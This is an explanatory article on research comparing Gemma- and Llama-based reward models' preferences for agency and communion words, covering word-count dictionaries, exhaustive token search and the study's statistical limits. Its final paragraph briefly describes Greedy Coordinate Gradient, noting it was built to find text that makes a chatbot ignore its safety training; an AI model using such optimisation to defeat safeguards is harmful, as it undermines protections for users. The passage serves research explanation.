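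Agency and communion are therefore dimensions of value in the sense that people's priorities differ along them. They are a sensible way to test whether someone puts more weight on personal goals or on other people, but a bad way to test whether someone prefers independence to control, because both count as agency.

### Do agency and communion compete?

Schwartz's theory implies that agentic and communal values often conflict, since it places power and achievement opposite universalism and benevolence. *Agentic and Communal Social Motives* (Locke, 2015) reviews evidence for this conflict. People, especially those with strong communal needs, sometimes hide or play down their successes so that others feel equally valued. Power tends to reduce compassion unless other motives counteract this effect. Some agentic rewards are also scarce, such as a gold medal or a promotion that only one person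 can get.

People who value agency more do not generally value communion less. In Abele's samples, the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.05 in Germany and 0.17 in Russia. Among the Spanish students, power and benevolence had a correlation of −0.12, a very small conflict. Trapnell and Paulhus suggest that agency and communion can look mutually exclusive in behaviour because society often makes people choose between them. Someone may care equally about career and family and still have to choose which to spend time on.

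Whether the two appear to compete also depends on the arithmetic. Many researchers subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, since some people call everything important. Suppose a questionnaire has equal numbers of agentic and communal items, and a person's average ratings for them are *A* and *C*. The overall average is (*A* + *C*)/2, and subtracting it gives

$$A - \frac{A + C}{2} = \frac{A - C}{2} \qquad\qquad C - \frac{A + C}{2} = -\frac{A - C}{2}$$

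One score is now exactly the negative of the other, so the two have a correlation of −1 across people, whatever those people value. The effect is weaker when the questionnaire covers a wider range of values. Token rankings are also relative, but agency and communion words make up a tiny part of a reward model's vocabulary, so both can rank near the top, as "freedom" and "LOVE" do in the Llama-based model.

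Bakan worried less about conflict between agency and communion than about having one without the other. He called agency without communion "unmitigated". The psychologists Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz later developed the idea of unmitigated communion, a focus on others to the exclusion of oneself. In their account, people high in unmitigated communion treat other people's problems as their own and feel uncomfortable accepting help. They also neglect their own needs and are more prone to anxiety and depression, which is not true of people who are simply high in communion.

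Unmitigated communion differs from simply being very high in communion because agency is missing, and partly because of the motive. People high in unmitigated communion often help others in order to feel worthwhile. Separate scores for agency and communion can show that someone is high in one and low in the other, but not why they help.

### Agency for communal ends

Abele's study suggests that communal values and seeing oneself as agentic can work together. In the German sample, people were more satisfied with their lives if they held communal values and saw themselves as agentic, while agentic values were unrelated to satisfaction once the analysis accounted for the other measures. In Russia, communal values went with greater satisfaction mainly among people who also saw themselves as agentic. A plausible reason is that caring about others is more rewarding for people who feel able to help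 them. But the surveys were online, and most respondents were university-educated. They were also surveyed only once, so satisfaction may equally have influenced their answers about traits and values.

Walker (2023) asks whether people of exceptional moral character integrate the "seemingly oppositional motives" of promoting oneself and promoting others. To study this question, Jeremy Frimer, Lawrence Walker and colleagues in 2011 interviewed 25 Canadians who had won a national award for volunteering and 25 people of similar backgrounds. The award winners expressed both more agency and more communion, and they connected the two more often.

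In 2012 the researchers analysed speeches and interviews by influential public figures. They distinguished between what a person wants as a means (an instrumental motive) and for its own sake (a terminal motive). The figures whom experts judged morally exemplary tended to treat agency as a means to communal ends, while the others tended to treat it as a means to more agency. Locke notes that people who treat communion as a means to agency, using friends and favours to gain wealth or status, may succeed but rarely win moral admiration.

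These results depend partly on what people mean by "moral". Experts are unlikely to call someone a moral exemplar unless that person's aims benefit others, so selecting exemplars almost meant selecting people with communal aims. It is more informative that the exemplars were also strongly agentic. A word list cannot capture this pattern, because it counts "power" as agentic without distinguishing someone who wants power to free prisoners from someone who wants it to take prisoners.

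Walker and Frimer (2015), in *Developmental Trajectories of Agency and Communion*, applied the same distinction to 140 Canadians in four age groups, from childhood to mid-adulthood. Agency was the main instrumental motive at every age. It was also the main terminal motive in the younger groups, but its lead over communion shrank with age and disappeared by mid-adulthood. Older groups more often used agency for communal goals. The groups consisted of different people, so some of the change could reflect differences between generations.

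Questionnaires give a different impression. Abele's participants, whose average age was about 28, rated communal values as more important than agentic ones (5.77 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale in Germany). But people give nothing up by calling honesty important, and agentic items such as "superiority" are unattractive to endorse. An interviewer who keeps asking why something matters may hear about motives that people would not tick on a form. Asking a reward model for the greatest thing ever, in one word, is much closer to a questionnaire than to such an interview.

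Agency and communion describe values but do not rank them. Walker and Frimer conclude that replacing agency with communion as the main terminal motive is an important goal for moral development. That is a moral view, and their data can show only how common the change is. Joyal-Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, analysed data on 176,216 people in 78 countries and found that a focus on others generally goes with more helping and less theft and violence. This might seem to support Walker and Frimer's view, but loyalty, a communal value, can keep a gang together as well as a family, and agentic values include a dissident's independence as well as a tyrant's control.

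## How are agency and communion turned into word lists?

Psychologists usually measure agency and communion in ordinary writing, such as letters or job advertisements, by listing words that express each dimension and counting how often they occur. Christian and colleagues used two such lists to decide which of a reward model's answers were agentic and which were communal, so their findings depend on which words are on the lists.

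### Counting words

The most widely used program for this is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which James Pennebaker and other psychologists have developed since the 1990s. Experts first draw up a list of words for each category, such as family or negative emotion. The program then goes through a text one word at a time, looks each word up, and adds one to the count of every category that includes it. A text's score for a category is

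$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words in the text that match the list}}{\text{all words in the text}}$$

The 2015 version of LIWC has nearly 6,400 entries, according to *Integrating open- and closed-ended questions on attitudes towards outgroups*, a study that used it on survey answers. Some entries are the beginning of a word followed by an asterisk, which stands for any ending. The manual for the 2007 version gives the example of hungr\*, which matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest".

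In the sentence "Her skills brought her success," Christian and colleagues count "skills" and "success" as agency words. Two of the five words match, so the sentence scores 40 for agency. It scores zero for communion, and both scores seem right.

"He lost his friends and never found love" has eight words, and two of them, "friends" and "love", are communal. The sentence therefore scores 25 percent for communion, although it describes a man who has none. The program doesn't account for "lost" and "never", which reverse the meaning, so the score is a poor measure of what a text claims. It is easier to defend as a measure of what a text is about, since whoever wrote this sentence was thinking about friendship and love.

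Critics have long made this objection. *Developing and validating the self-transcendent emotion dictionary for text analysis* lists context, irony, sarcasm and words with several meanings among the things word counting misses, but notes that word counting is still the most popular approach. The method takes few resources, and anyone can check which words produced a score.

### The Big Two dictionaries

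Researchers had already looked for agency and communion in obituaries, job advertisements and letters of recommendation. One study found that recommendation letters for academic jobs described women as more communal and less agentic than men. But researchers usually wrote their own word lists or had judges read every text, so their results were hard to compare. In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) therefore developed a standard list for each dimension in LIWC's format and tested the lists in four studies.

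In the first study, a committee of trained judges proposed words for each dimension, tested the lists on real texts, then decided which words to keep, remove or add. According to *The Big Two*, a set of slides summarising the paper, the committee had six to eight members, and the final lists had 192 entries for agency and 184 for communion. On six large collections of text, the lists performed at least as well as other mainstream psychological dictionaries.

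The judges worked from a single definition of the two dimensions. A committee that started from Bakan's definition of agency, which included isolation and aloneness, might have chosen some very different words. The researchers also built a second pair of lists from words associated with the two concepts, but these lists worked less well. The words people use to discuss the idea of agency are evidently not the best guide to agency in their writing. Both versions are public, and liwca, a software package for loading such dictionaries, uses the committee's version by default.

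The published lists appear to cover both "love" and "freedom". Christian and colleagues count "Freedom" and "Opportunity" as agency, and "Love", "Compassion" and "Harmony" as communion. They only wrote out the possible endings of published entries, so the published lists must contain either these words or shorter forms that match them.

### Do the lists measure what they should?

The second study compared the lists with existing LIWC categories. One measure was direct overlap, which is the number of entries that two lists share divided by the number of different entries in the two lists together:

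$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists have an overlap of 1, but lists of very different lengths have a low overlap even when one contains the other. If all 50 entries of a short list were also among the 192 agency entries, the overlap would be 50/192, or about 0.26. The measure is therefore more useful for finding which category is closest to a list than for judging how close it is.

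The other measure was semantic similarity, calculated with a statistical method called latent semantic analysis. This method represents each word as a vector in a space with many dimensions, based on the texts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar texts have vectors that point in similar directions, so researchers can compare two lists even if they share no words.

The communion list was closest to LIWC's affiliation category, followed by friends, social words and family. The agency list was closest to achievement and reward. Unrelated categories showed little or no correspondence with either list. This is reassuring, but it mostly shows that two groups of experts agree, and the groups overlapped, since Ryan Boyd, one of the dictionary's developers, also works on LIWC.

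Unexpectedly, agency did not correlate with LIWC's categories for power and work. The power category includes words for both high and low power, such as "rich" and "poor", and the work category includes communal words such as "team" and "collaboration". People can also be agentic without having power over anyone, for example when they quit smoking. So a model that ranks the words on this agency list highly may not rank words about power highly.

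The third study compared the lists with human judgement. In earlier research, 116 American adults had rated 42 common professions for competence and warmth. Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues used about 80,000 Reuters news reports from 1996 and 1997 to measure how similar each profession's name was to the agency and communion lists. These similarities matched the ratings fairly well, and better than similarities to any of the related LIWC categories did.

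That is probably the best evidence for the lists, because the people who rated the professions had no part in choosing the words. But it tests each list as a whole, so individual words could still be on the wrong list. The raters also judged competence, which is only one side of agency, so their ratings can support words like "skills" but provide little evidence about whether words for independence, such as "freedom", belong on the same list.

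The fourth study applied the lists to a set of 20,000 Monster.com job advertisements, from which the researchers selected those for jobs done mainly by men or mainly by women. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs used more agentic than communal words, and those for female-dominated jobs did the opposite. The larger the share of men in an occupation, the more agentic and the less communal its advertisements were.

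This shows that the lists detect a difference that psychologists expected. But the difference could come from the work each job involves, rather than from employers choosing their words with gender in mind. An advertisement for a nurse will probably mention care and support whoever is likely to apply.

### Writing out the endings

Christian and colleagues had models score each word as an answer, rather than counting words in a text, and then looked at how highly the agency and communion words ranked. A model can only score complete words, so the researchers had to turn each entry like achiev\* into a list of actual words.

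A computer could find every word that begins with an entry's letters, but many of them would be wrong. The agency entry win\* also matches "winter" and "wing", and the communion entry meant to find "compassionate" also matches "compass". In ordinary text, a mistake like this matters only if the word occurs. An advertisement for a window cleaner would get a higher agency score because of the word "window", but most advertisements would be unaffected. But in a list of words to be ranked, "winter" would count as much as "winner".

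Christian and colleagues therefore wrote out the plausible endings by hand. This turned the 376 published entries into 963 words, about 2.6 per entry, of which 162 were nouns. Entries with many endings now have more influence, because "achieve", "achiever" and "achievement" count as three agency words, while an entry with no asterisk counts as one.

Another team would probably have written a somewhat different list. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, a comparison of software that checks job advertisements for gendered language, found that results can differ significantly depending on how a program matches word fragments and counts the matches. Christian and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can at least repeat the analysis with different word endings.

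They used the full list for some analyses and only part of it for others:

| Words | Number | Where Christian and colleagues used them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All written-out words | 963 | Scores for whole vocabularies, both from their 2025 study and from reward models they trained themselves |
| Nouns | 162 | Ten existing reward models, each asked 54 questions |
| Lower-case nouns that are single tokens in both Gemma and Llama | 82 | Log probabilities of the language models behind the reward models |

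Whole-vocabulary scores cover only single tokens, so they leave out any listed word that a model splits into several. As the last row shows, only about half of the nouns are single tokens in both vocabularies.

The number of words in the ten-model comparison is unclear. The main text gives 263, even in the March 2026 revision, but according to two appendices the comparison used the 162 nouns. The appendices are more detailed and give reasons for the choice, so the researchers probably used the nouns. The 263 could be a count of something else, such as different spellings or capitalised forms, or a mistake. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the researchers saw the same pattern when they went back to their older data and included verbs and adjectives.

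### Nouns and verbs

One reason for using only nouns was to reduce computation. A reward model has to run once for every answer it scores. With ten models and 54 questions, 162 nouns require 87,480 runs, while all 963 words would require 520,020. The other reason was that the grammatical answer to a question about the greatest "thing" is a noun, and language models are more sensitive to this than reward models are. A language model might give "achieve" a low probability only because it is a verb.

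Verbs express agency particularly well. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, used existing collections of word ratings and found that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns. They also found that, in large sets of texts, writers who use more verbs tend to use more agentic words, but not more communal ones. This makes sense because a verb usually describes somebody doing something.

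The new dictionaries were developed partly because earlier lists of agentic and communal words consisted mostly of adjectives. Keeping only the nouns leaves out the verbs again. This probably makes the agency list represent agency less well than the original did, while the communion list should lose less. Llama and Gemma are tested on the same words, so the change favours neither model. Comparing how two models rank the same agency words is therefore more reliable than comparing agency with communion within a single model.

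### Words in context

One-word answers avoid some of the problems of counting words in sentences, such as negation. When a reward model scores the answer "love", there is no "never" before it to reverse its meaning. Words with several meanings are still a problem. "Lead" could mean managing people or the metal, and the question does not always make clear which is meant.

Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025), in *BERTAgent*, developed an alternative for agency in sentences. BERTAgent is a language model that they trained further on texts that people had rated for agency. It reads a whole phrase and gives it a score, which is negative if the phrase expresses a lack of agency. Word counting has no equivalent of a negative score, because a text can't contain fewer than zero agency words. The documentation for BERTAgent includes these examples:

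| Phrase | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "striving to achieve my goals" | 0.73 |
| "struggling to achieve my goals" | −0.67 |
| "hard working individual" | 0.44 |
| "hardly working individual" | −0.57 |
| "this politician runs for office and he will lead us" | 0.58 |
| "this car runs on gasoline with lead" | −0.03 |

The first two phrases differ by one word, and "achieve" would count as agency in both. BERTAgent also distinguishes the two meanings of "lead". In four validation studies, Nikadon and colleagues found that it agreed more closely with other measures of agency than earlier tools did, and better distinguished agency from other things.

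Some of BERTAgent's scores are still debatable. "Struggling to achieve my goals" scores lower than "unable to survive", at −0.57, although someone who is struggling is at least trying. Its scores are also harder to explain than a word count, which can be traced to the words that matched. It measures only agency, so researchers would need another tool for communion.

A further difficulty with using BERTAgent to study language models is that it is itself a pretrained language model and may have biases from its training text. If it rated Llama's answers as more agentic than Gemma's, some of that difference could come from BERTAgent. A fixed word list has the biases of the people who wrote it, but those biases are visible and do not depend on another model's pretraining.

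### Pleasant words and common words

The committee chose words for their meaning, so one list may well contain more pleasant or more common words than the other. Abele and colleagues found in 2008 that people tend to rate communal words as more pleasant than agentic ones. *The Big Two* mentions the role of positive and negative words as a question for future research.

A difference in pleasantness between the two word lists could look like a difference in values between models. Suppose communion words are on average half a point more pleasant than agency words on some scale. If each point of pleasantness moves a word up 4,000 places in one model's ranking, communion words gain 2,000 places over agency words. If each point moves a word up only 2,000 places in another model's ranking, they gain 1,000. The first model then seems to favour communion more than the second, even though both rankings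 depend only on pleasantness.

Christian and colleagues also asked the models for the worst thing ever, but this doesn't solve the problem. Pleasant words should move down, and further in the model that is more sensitive to pleasantness. The apparent leaning would therefore reverse, just as it would if the model really did favour communion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally pleasant words or adjust for each word's pleasantness.

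The second question is more useful for ruling out an effect of word frequency. A model that overrates common words should overrate them whether it is asked about the best thing or the worst. If the difference between two models reverses when the question changes from best to worst, word frequency alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Other languages

The published lists are in English. *Beyond English*, a review of text analysis across languages, describes how researchers have adapted LIWC's own dictionaries to at least a dozen other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Translating a list is harder than looking up each word. The Polish word *broniłam*, for example, means "I was defending" and also shows that the speaker is a woman. *Promotion and prevention regulatory focus LIWC dictionary. Polish adaptation and validation* reports that the Polish version of one English list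 needed many more word forms to cover about the same meanings.

Another option is to translate the texts. *Integrating open- and closed-ended questions on attitudes towards outgroups* used Google Translate on its Polish survey answers before applying LIWC, on the advice of LIWC's developers. That works for sentences, but a single token gives a translation program very little context.

The vocabularies of Gemma and Llama include many languages, and an English list covers only part of them. It has no entry for 爱, the Chinese character for "love", so a model could rank that token near the top without affecting its communion score. English lists can show how a model ranks English words for agency and communion, but the model could rank the Chinese or Polish words differently.

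## What do reward models prefer when every word is scored?

Scoring every word in a reward model's vocabulary can reveal favourites that a hand-picked list might miss. One of the small Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring answers is "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Few people would have thought to test it, but Christian and colleagues found it in 2025 because they scored the whole vocabulary. In 2026 they combined this approach with the word lists for agency and communion.

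### Scoring a whole vocabulary

In exhaustive token search, the researchers write the question as a user's message and put a single token where the assistant's reply would go. The reward model scores the pair. They repeat this for every token, then rank the tokens by score. One question takes about 128,000 runs for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma, for a total of roughly 1.8 million across the ten models in the study.

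Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. There are too many longer answers to search this way, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of just two tokens.

Christian and colleagues chose the ten models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3.

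A form of "love" ranked first in eight of the ten models. The two exceptions were both built on Llama; one ranked "LIFE" first, and the other was the model that ranked "freedom" first. The pair that made the families look so different is therefore not typical, because four of the six Llama-based models also ranked a form of "love" first.

The two models in that pair differed more at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In a later search over short phrases, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. If low scores reflected only hostility, the word should have scored high as an answer for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect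 that such words occurred mainly in responses marked as unsafe in the training data. A low score may therefore reflect the kind of response a word appeared in more than the value of what it names.

### Best, worst and frequent words

The 2025 study also asked about "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and analysed the answers using two existing lists of emotional words, one of which rates words from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher than negative ones as answers to the "greatest" and "best" questions. The scores also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones, in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best". For "worst", differences among negative words affected the scores more on average than differences among positive ones, but only five models clearly showed this.

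People show a similar framing effect. Suppose one holiday has striking advantages and equally striking drawbacks, and another is unremarkable in both respects. People tend to name the first both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

The ranking for "worst" is not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". Most tokens are poor answers to both questions, and a few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", score well on both. The "worst" ranking therefore adds information that is useful for comparing model families.

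Frequent words also tended to score higher. This link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Christian and colleagues compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have seen often. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so they repeated the analysis, adjusting for emotional tone. The effect then remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", though it appeared in eight for "worst". Much of the apparent preference for common words in answers to the positive questions was therefore probably a preference for pleasant words.

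The remaining preference for common words is still odd, because preference training should teach a model about quality, and common words are not better than rare ones. The researchers suggest that the reward models inherited some of this preference from their base models, which learned to predict common words.

### Comparison with human choices

Reward models are supposed to stand in for human judgement, so Christian and colleagues compared them with rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things with Wikipedia pages, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks which they rank higher. The site turns the answers into a ranking using the Elo system from chess, in which a win against a highly rated opponent counts for more. The researchers collected 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. They had the reward models score the same items as answers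 to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order (*S*) and how many they put in opposite orders (*O*). If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order follows directly from it:

$$\tau = \frac{S - O}{S + O} \qquad\qquad \frac{S}{S+O} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

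The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. The reward models therefore resemble one another more than they resemble these users, but they still differ considerably. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

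EloEverything's users ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh. The models ranked both about 320th on average, which is still in the top 5%. The gap was much larger for sex, and for "Black people", which users ranked around 200th and the models around 6,600th. Most of the models' top-ranked items were emotional, such as "Hope" and "Happiness". Christian and colleagues think that models which learn only from text may undervalue things people know through their bodies and senses. For example, people ranked "Breathing" much higher than the models did.

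The comparison has limits as a test of human values. EloEverything's users are volunteers who don't represent any wider population. They see pictures, and some items were compared only a few times. People also don't share a single ranking that a reward model could match, and *Reward Model Perspectives* found that reward models align poorly with several demographic groups. The researchers did not use the human ranking to test agency and communion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Gemma-based or the Llama-based models are closer to people on these dimensions.

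### Ten models and 54 questions

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues gave the same ten models more questions. They varied three parts of the original wording: the superlative ("greatest", "best" or "most good"), the scope ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world"), and the request for a short answer ("in one word", "in a single word" or a separate sentence at the end). The combinations made 27 questions. Another 27 asked for the "worst", "most terrible" or "most bad" thing.

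For each model and question, the researchers ranked the listed words by score and took the median rank of each category, meaning the rank of its middle word. Suppose that there are only three agency words (freedom, success and skills) and three communion words (love, friends and trust). Two imaginary models, G and L, rank them as follows, with the highest-scoring word first:

| Question | Model | Ranking | Agency median | Communion median | Agency minus communion |
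| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | G | love, friends, trust, freedom, success, skills | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Best | L | love, freedom, friends, success, trust, skills | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst | G | skills, success, freedom, trust, friends, love | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Worst | L | skills, trust, success, friends, freedom, love | 3 | 4 | −1 |

A smaller number means a better rank. When the prompt asks for the best thing, both models rank communion above agency, and L still ranks "love" first. The gap is smaller in L than in G, and the study finds that Llama-based models favour agency only in this relative sense.

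The difference between the two models in the last column is 3 − 1 = 2 for the best thing and −3 − (−1) = −2 for the worst. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 4. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction because the effect of the category depends on the model, and that dependence changes with the question. If word frequency alone had raised L's scores for agency words, equally for both questions, the difference would be 2 each time and the interaction would be zero.

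The real data followed the pattern of the example. With positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. With negative questions, both differences reversed. The three-way interaction was statistically significant (p < .001), as were all four separate comparisons (p < .01).

These differences had a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and psychologists usually call a value near 0.5 medium. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a *d* of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The families' results therefore overlap a great deal, and knowing that a reward model uses Llama would help only a little in predicting how it ranks agency words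 on a particular question.

The results for agency and communion are also not independent here. For this comparison, the researchers scored only words from the lists. If they ranked the agency and communion nouns together, as they appear to have done, agency words could move up only if communion words moved down. Finding that Llama-based models rank agency higher would then be almost the same as finding that they rank communion lower.

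The older data from the whole-vocabulary search do not have this problem, because both categories can rank above the many thousands of other tokens. These data show the same leanings, but they cover only one positive and one negative question, which Christian and colleagues considered too few for a statistical test.

### The ten highest-scoring words

A category's median doesn't show how high its best-scoring words rank. If "freedom" moved from 40th to first, the median for agency might not change. The top of the ranking probably matters more for a finished assistant, because reinforcement learning pushes it towards high-scoring responses. Christian and colleagues therefore also counted the agency and communion words among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens, using only tokens that exist in both vocabularies.

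They report that the top ten tokens for Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion tokens and no agency tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

The lists the researchers published in 2025 show roughly where these averages come from. The table gives the top answer to the "greatest thing" question and the number of agency and communion words in the top ten. "Connection" is counted as communion and "opportunity" as agency. Most developers are listed under the names they use to share models online.

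| Developer | Base model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench rank, January 2025 | Top answer | Communion | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27 | 2 | love | 5 | 0 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27 | 3 | love | 5 | 0 |
| Skywork, first version | Gemma 2 | 27 | 5 | love | 5 | 0 |
| Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2 | 31 | love | 5 | 0 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 10 | life | 1 | 0 |
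| nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 11 | love | 5 | 0 |
| LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 12 | love | 3 | 2 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8 | 17 | love | 5 | 0 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3 | 19 | freedom | 4 | 4 |
| RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 | 20 | love | 5 | 1 |

By this count, the six Llama-based models have 23 communion tokens in total, an average of about 3.8, which is close to the reported 3.67. But they have only seven agency tokens, an average of about 1.2, while the reported average is 2.33. Dividing seven by three, the number of Llama-based models with any agency tokens in the top ten, gives 2.33. The published figure therefore seems to leave out the three models that had none, which makes the leaning at the top look about twice as strong as it was. The reported average rank of the agency tokens, 6.67, also fits this explanation.

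More than half of the agency tokens come from the one model that ranked "freedom" first. All five communion tokens in each Gemma-based top-ten list are spellings of "love", with or without capitals or a leading space. The lists therefore show that Gemma-based models consistently rank "love" very highly, but they give little evidence of how these models rank "friendship" or "trust".

The median ranks draw on many words, so they are better evidence of a leaning towards a whole category. The top tens are better evidence of what a model would reward most, and the main difference between the families in those lists is that agency words sometimes appear alongside "love" in the Llama-based models.

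### Moral foundations

Christian and colleagues ran the same comparison with a second set of word lists, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2. The dictionary is based on a theory that people's moral intuitions concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity). It lists virtues and vices for each of these, and the researchers used the virtues.

| Foundation | Family that ranks its words higher as the best thing | Family that ranks its words higher as the worst thing |
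| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

All five differences were statistically significant for the positive questions, but only the difference in care reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did for both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both. The results for the positive questions alone appear to fit the other results, because care is close to communion and authority is close to the power side of agency.

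A preference for authority should make authority words score lower as answers to a question about the worst thing. When they rise for both questions, the cause is probably something other than value, such as how familiar the words are to the model or how readily it accepts them as one-word answers. Words like "authority" may also suit both questions, since people both respect authority and complain about it. Either way, the results for loyalty, authority and sanctity are weak evidence about values.

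They also make the reversal for agency and communion more informative. Four of the five moral foundations did not show a clear reversal, so the method does not guarantee one. However, a difference in how strongly the two families favour pleasant words could still produce a reversal.

### Could something other than the base model explain it?

Christian and colleagues first noticed the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in these ten models, which were not chosen for an experiment on base models. They then tested it on the same models with new questions. The 2026 comparison therefore shows that the difference persists when the questions are reworded, but it does not test whether a new set of reward models would differ in the same way.

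Model size could also explain the pattern, because no Gemma-based model is the same size as any Llama-based one. The Gemma-based models have 27 or 2 billion parameters, and the Llama-based ones have 8 or 3 billion. However, an effect that rose or fell steadily with size would not easily produce this pattern, since the Gemma group contains both the largest and the smallest models, and all four Gemma-based models have "love" in the top five.

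The developers and their methods are harder to rule out as explanations. LxzGordon and RLHFlow contributed only Llama-based models, and those models account for three of the seven agency tokens. Skywork contributed two versions of the same Gemma-based model, so the four Gemma-based models are not fully independent cases.

Their training also differed. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes the method behind the two models from nicolinho. The method keeps the underlying language model frozen. It first trains small added layers to estimate a range of possible scores for qualities such as helpfulness, then trains another small network to weight those qualities for each request. If Dorka trained both models in the sample this way, the added layers could only use what the underlying models already represented, whereas ordinary preference training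 would have changed the underlying models too.

Three developers built reward models on both families, which allows a closer comparison. Ray2333's small models are the pair that differ clearly over "love" and "freedom", but its 8-billion-parameter Llama model has no agency words in its top ten. Neither of Skywork's version 0.2 models has any agency words there either, though the Llama-based one has far fewer communion words. The two models from nicolinho have identical counts, and "Freedom" is just outside the Llama-based model's top ten. These comparisons mostly point the same way, but the difference at the top is dramatic in only one.

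### How much evidence do ten models provide?

The small p-values might suggest more evidence than ten models can supply. To test a difference between the families, the researchers used permutation tests, which shuffle the data repeatedly and count how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. If the only thing to shuffle is which four of the ten models carry the label "Gemma", there are just

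$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 210$$

possible arrangements. One of them is the real one, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/210, or about 0.005. The values below .001 must also depend on having many questions for each model.

Those questions are not independent evidence. "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and "What, in a single word, is the best thing ever?" are almost the same, and in 2025 even "best" and "greatest" produced closely matching scores. The researchers' main statistical model partly allows for this by grouping the results by reward model. But adding questions can only make the measurement of these ten models more precise, and can't show that another ten reward models would be similar.

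In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes more directly. They calculated how closely each pair of models agreed in ranking the shared vocabulary, then tested whether four things predicted that agreement: a shared base model, a shared developer, similar size, and similar rank on RewardBench. Each predicted agreement on its own (p < .001), and the base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation.

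When they put all four into one regression, similarity in RewardBench rank was by far the strongest predictor (p < .0001). The effect of the base model weakened to p < .10, short of the usual .05 threshold, and the effects of developer and size were no stronger. A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes predictors to find the best combination, kept both RewardBench rank and the base model. Together they explained 80% of the variation, with coefficients of 0.69 for rank and only 0.05 for the base model.

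This is a real weakness in the early evidence, but the regression could not separate the two causes well. It measured the similarity of two ranks as

$$\text{rank similarity} = \frac{1}{1 + |\text{rank}_1 - \text{rank}_2|}$$

The similarity is 0.5 between models ranked second and third, and about 0.05 between models ranked second and twentieth. The three large Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, and all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. Models with similar ranks therefore usually had the same base model. The only exception was the small Gemma-based model, which ranked 31st.

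The choice of base model may also affect a reward model's performance on RewardBench, in which case adjusting for rank removes some of the effect the researchers were looking for. The regression also used every shared token, including pieces of words and code, so it could miss a difference confined to words about values. The regression therefore doesn't settle whether the base model matters for agency and communion. Better tests came in 2026, when the researchers examined the base models themselves and trained new reward models under matched conditions.

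Even a clear result for these ten models would cover only part of the field. *HARVE* (2026), a study of how to make reward models harder to exploit, includes two of the same models and others built on Qwen3, InternLM2 and Mistral. We can't infer the preferences of those others from the contrast between Gemma and Llama.

### Other questions and longer answers

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers limit what they can ask. They point out that their results stayed consistent when they went from three questions to 54, which is reassuring because small changes in phrasing often affect language models. But all 54 questions ask for the best or worst "thing". Asking what makes a good life, or what a particular person should do next, could produce different words.

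In their reply about length, the researchers cite their 2025 study, which used a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for high-scoring answers several tokens long. The method starts with a string of placeholder tokens, uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, and keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. Other researchers designed it to find text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. Unlike exhaustive search, it can miss the best answer.

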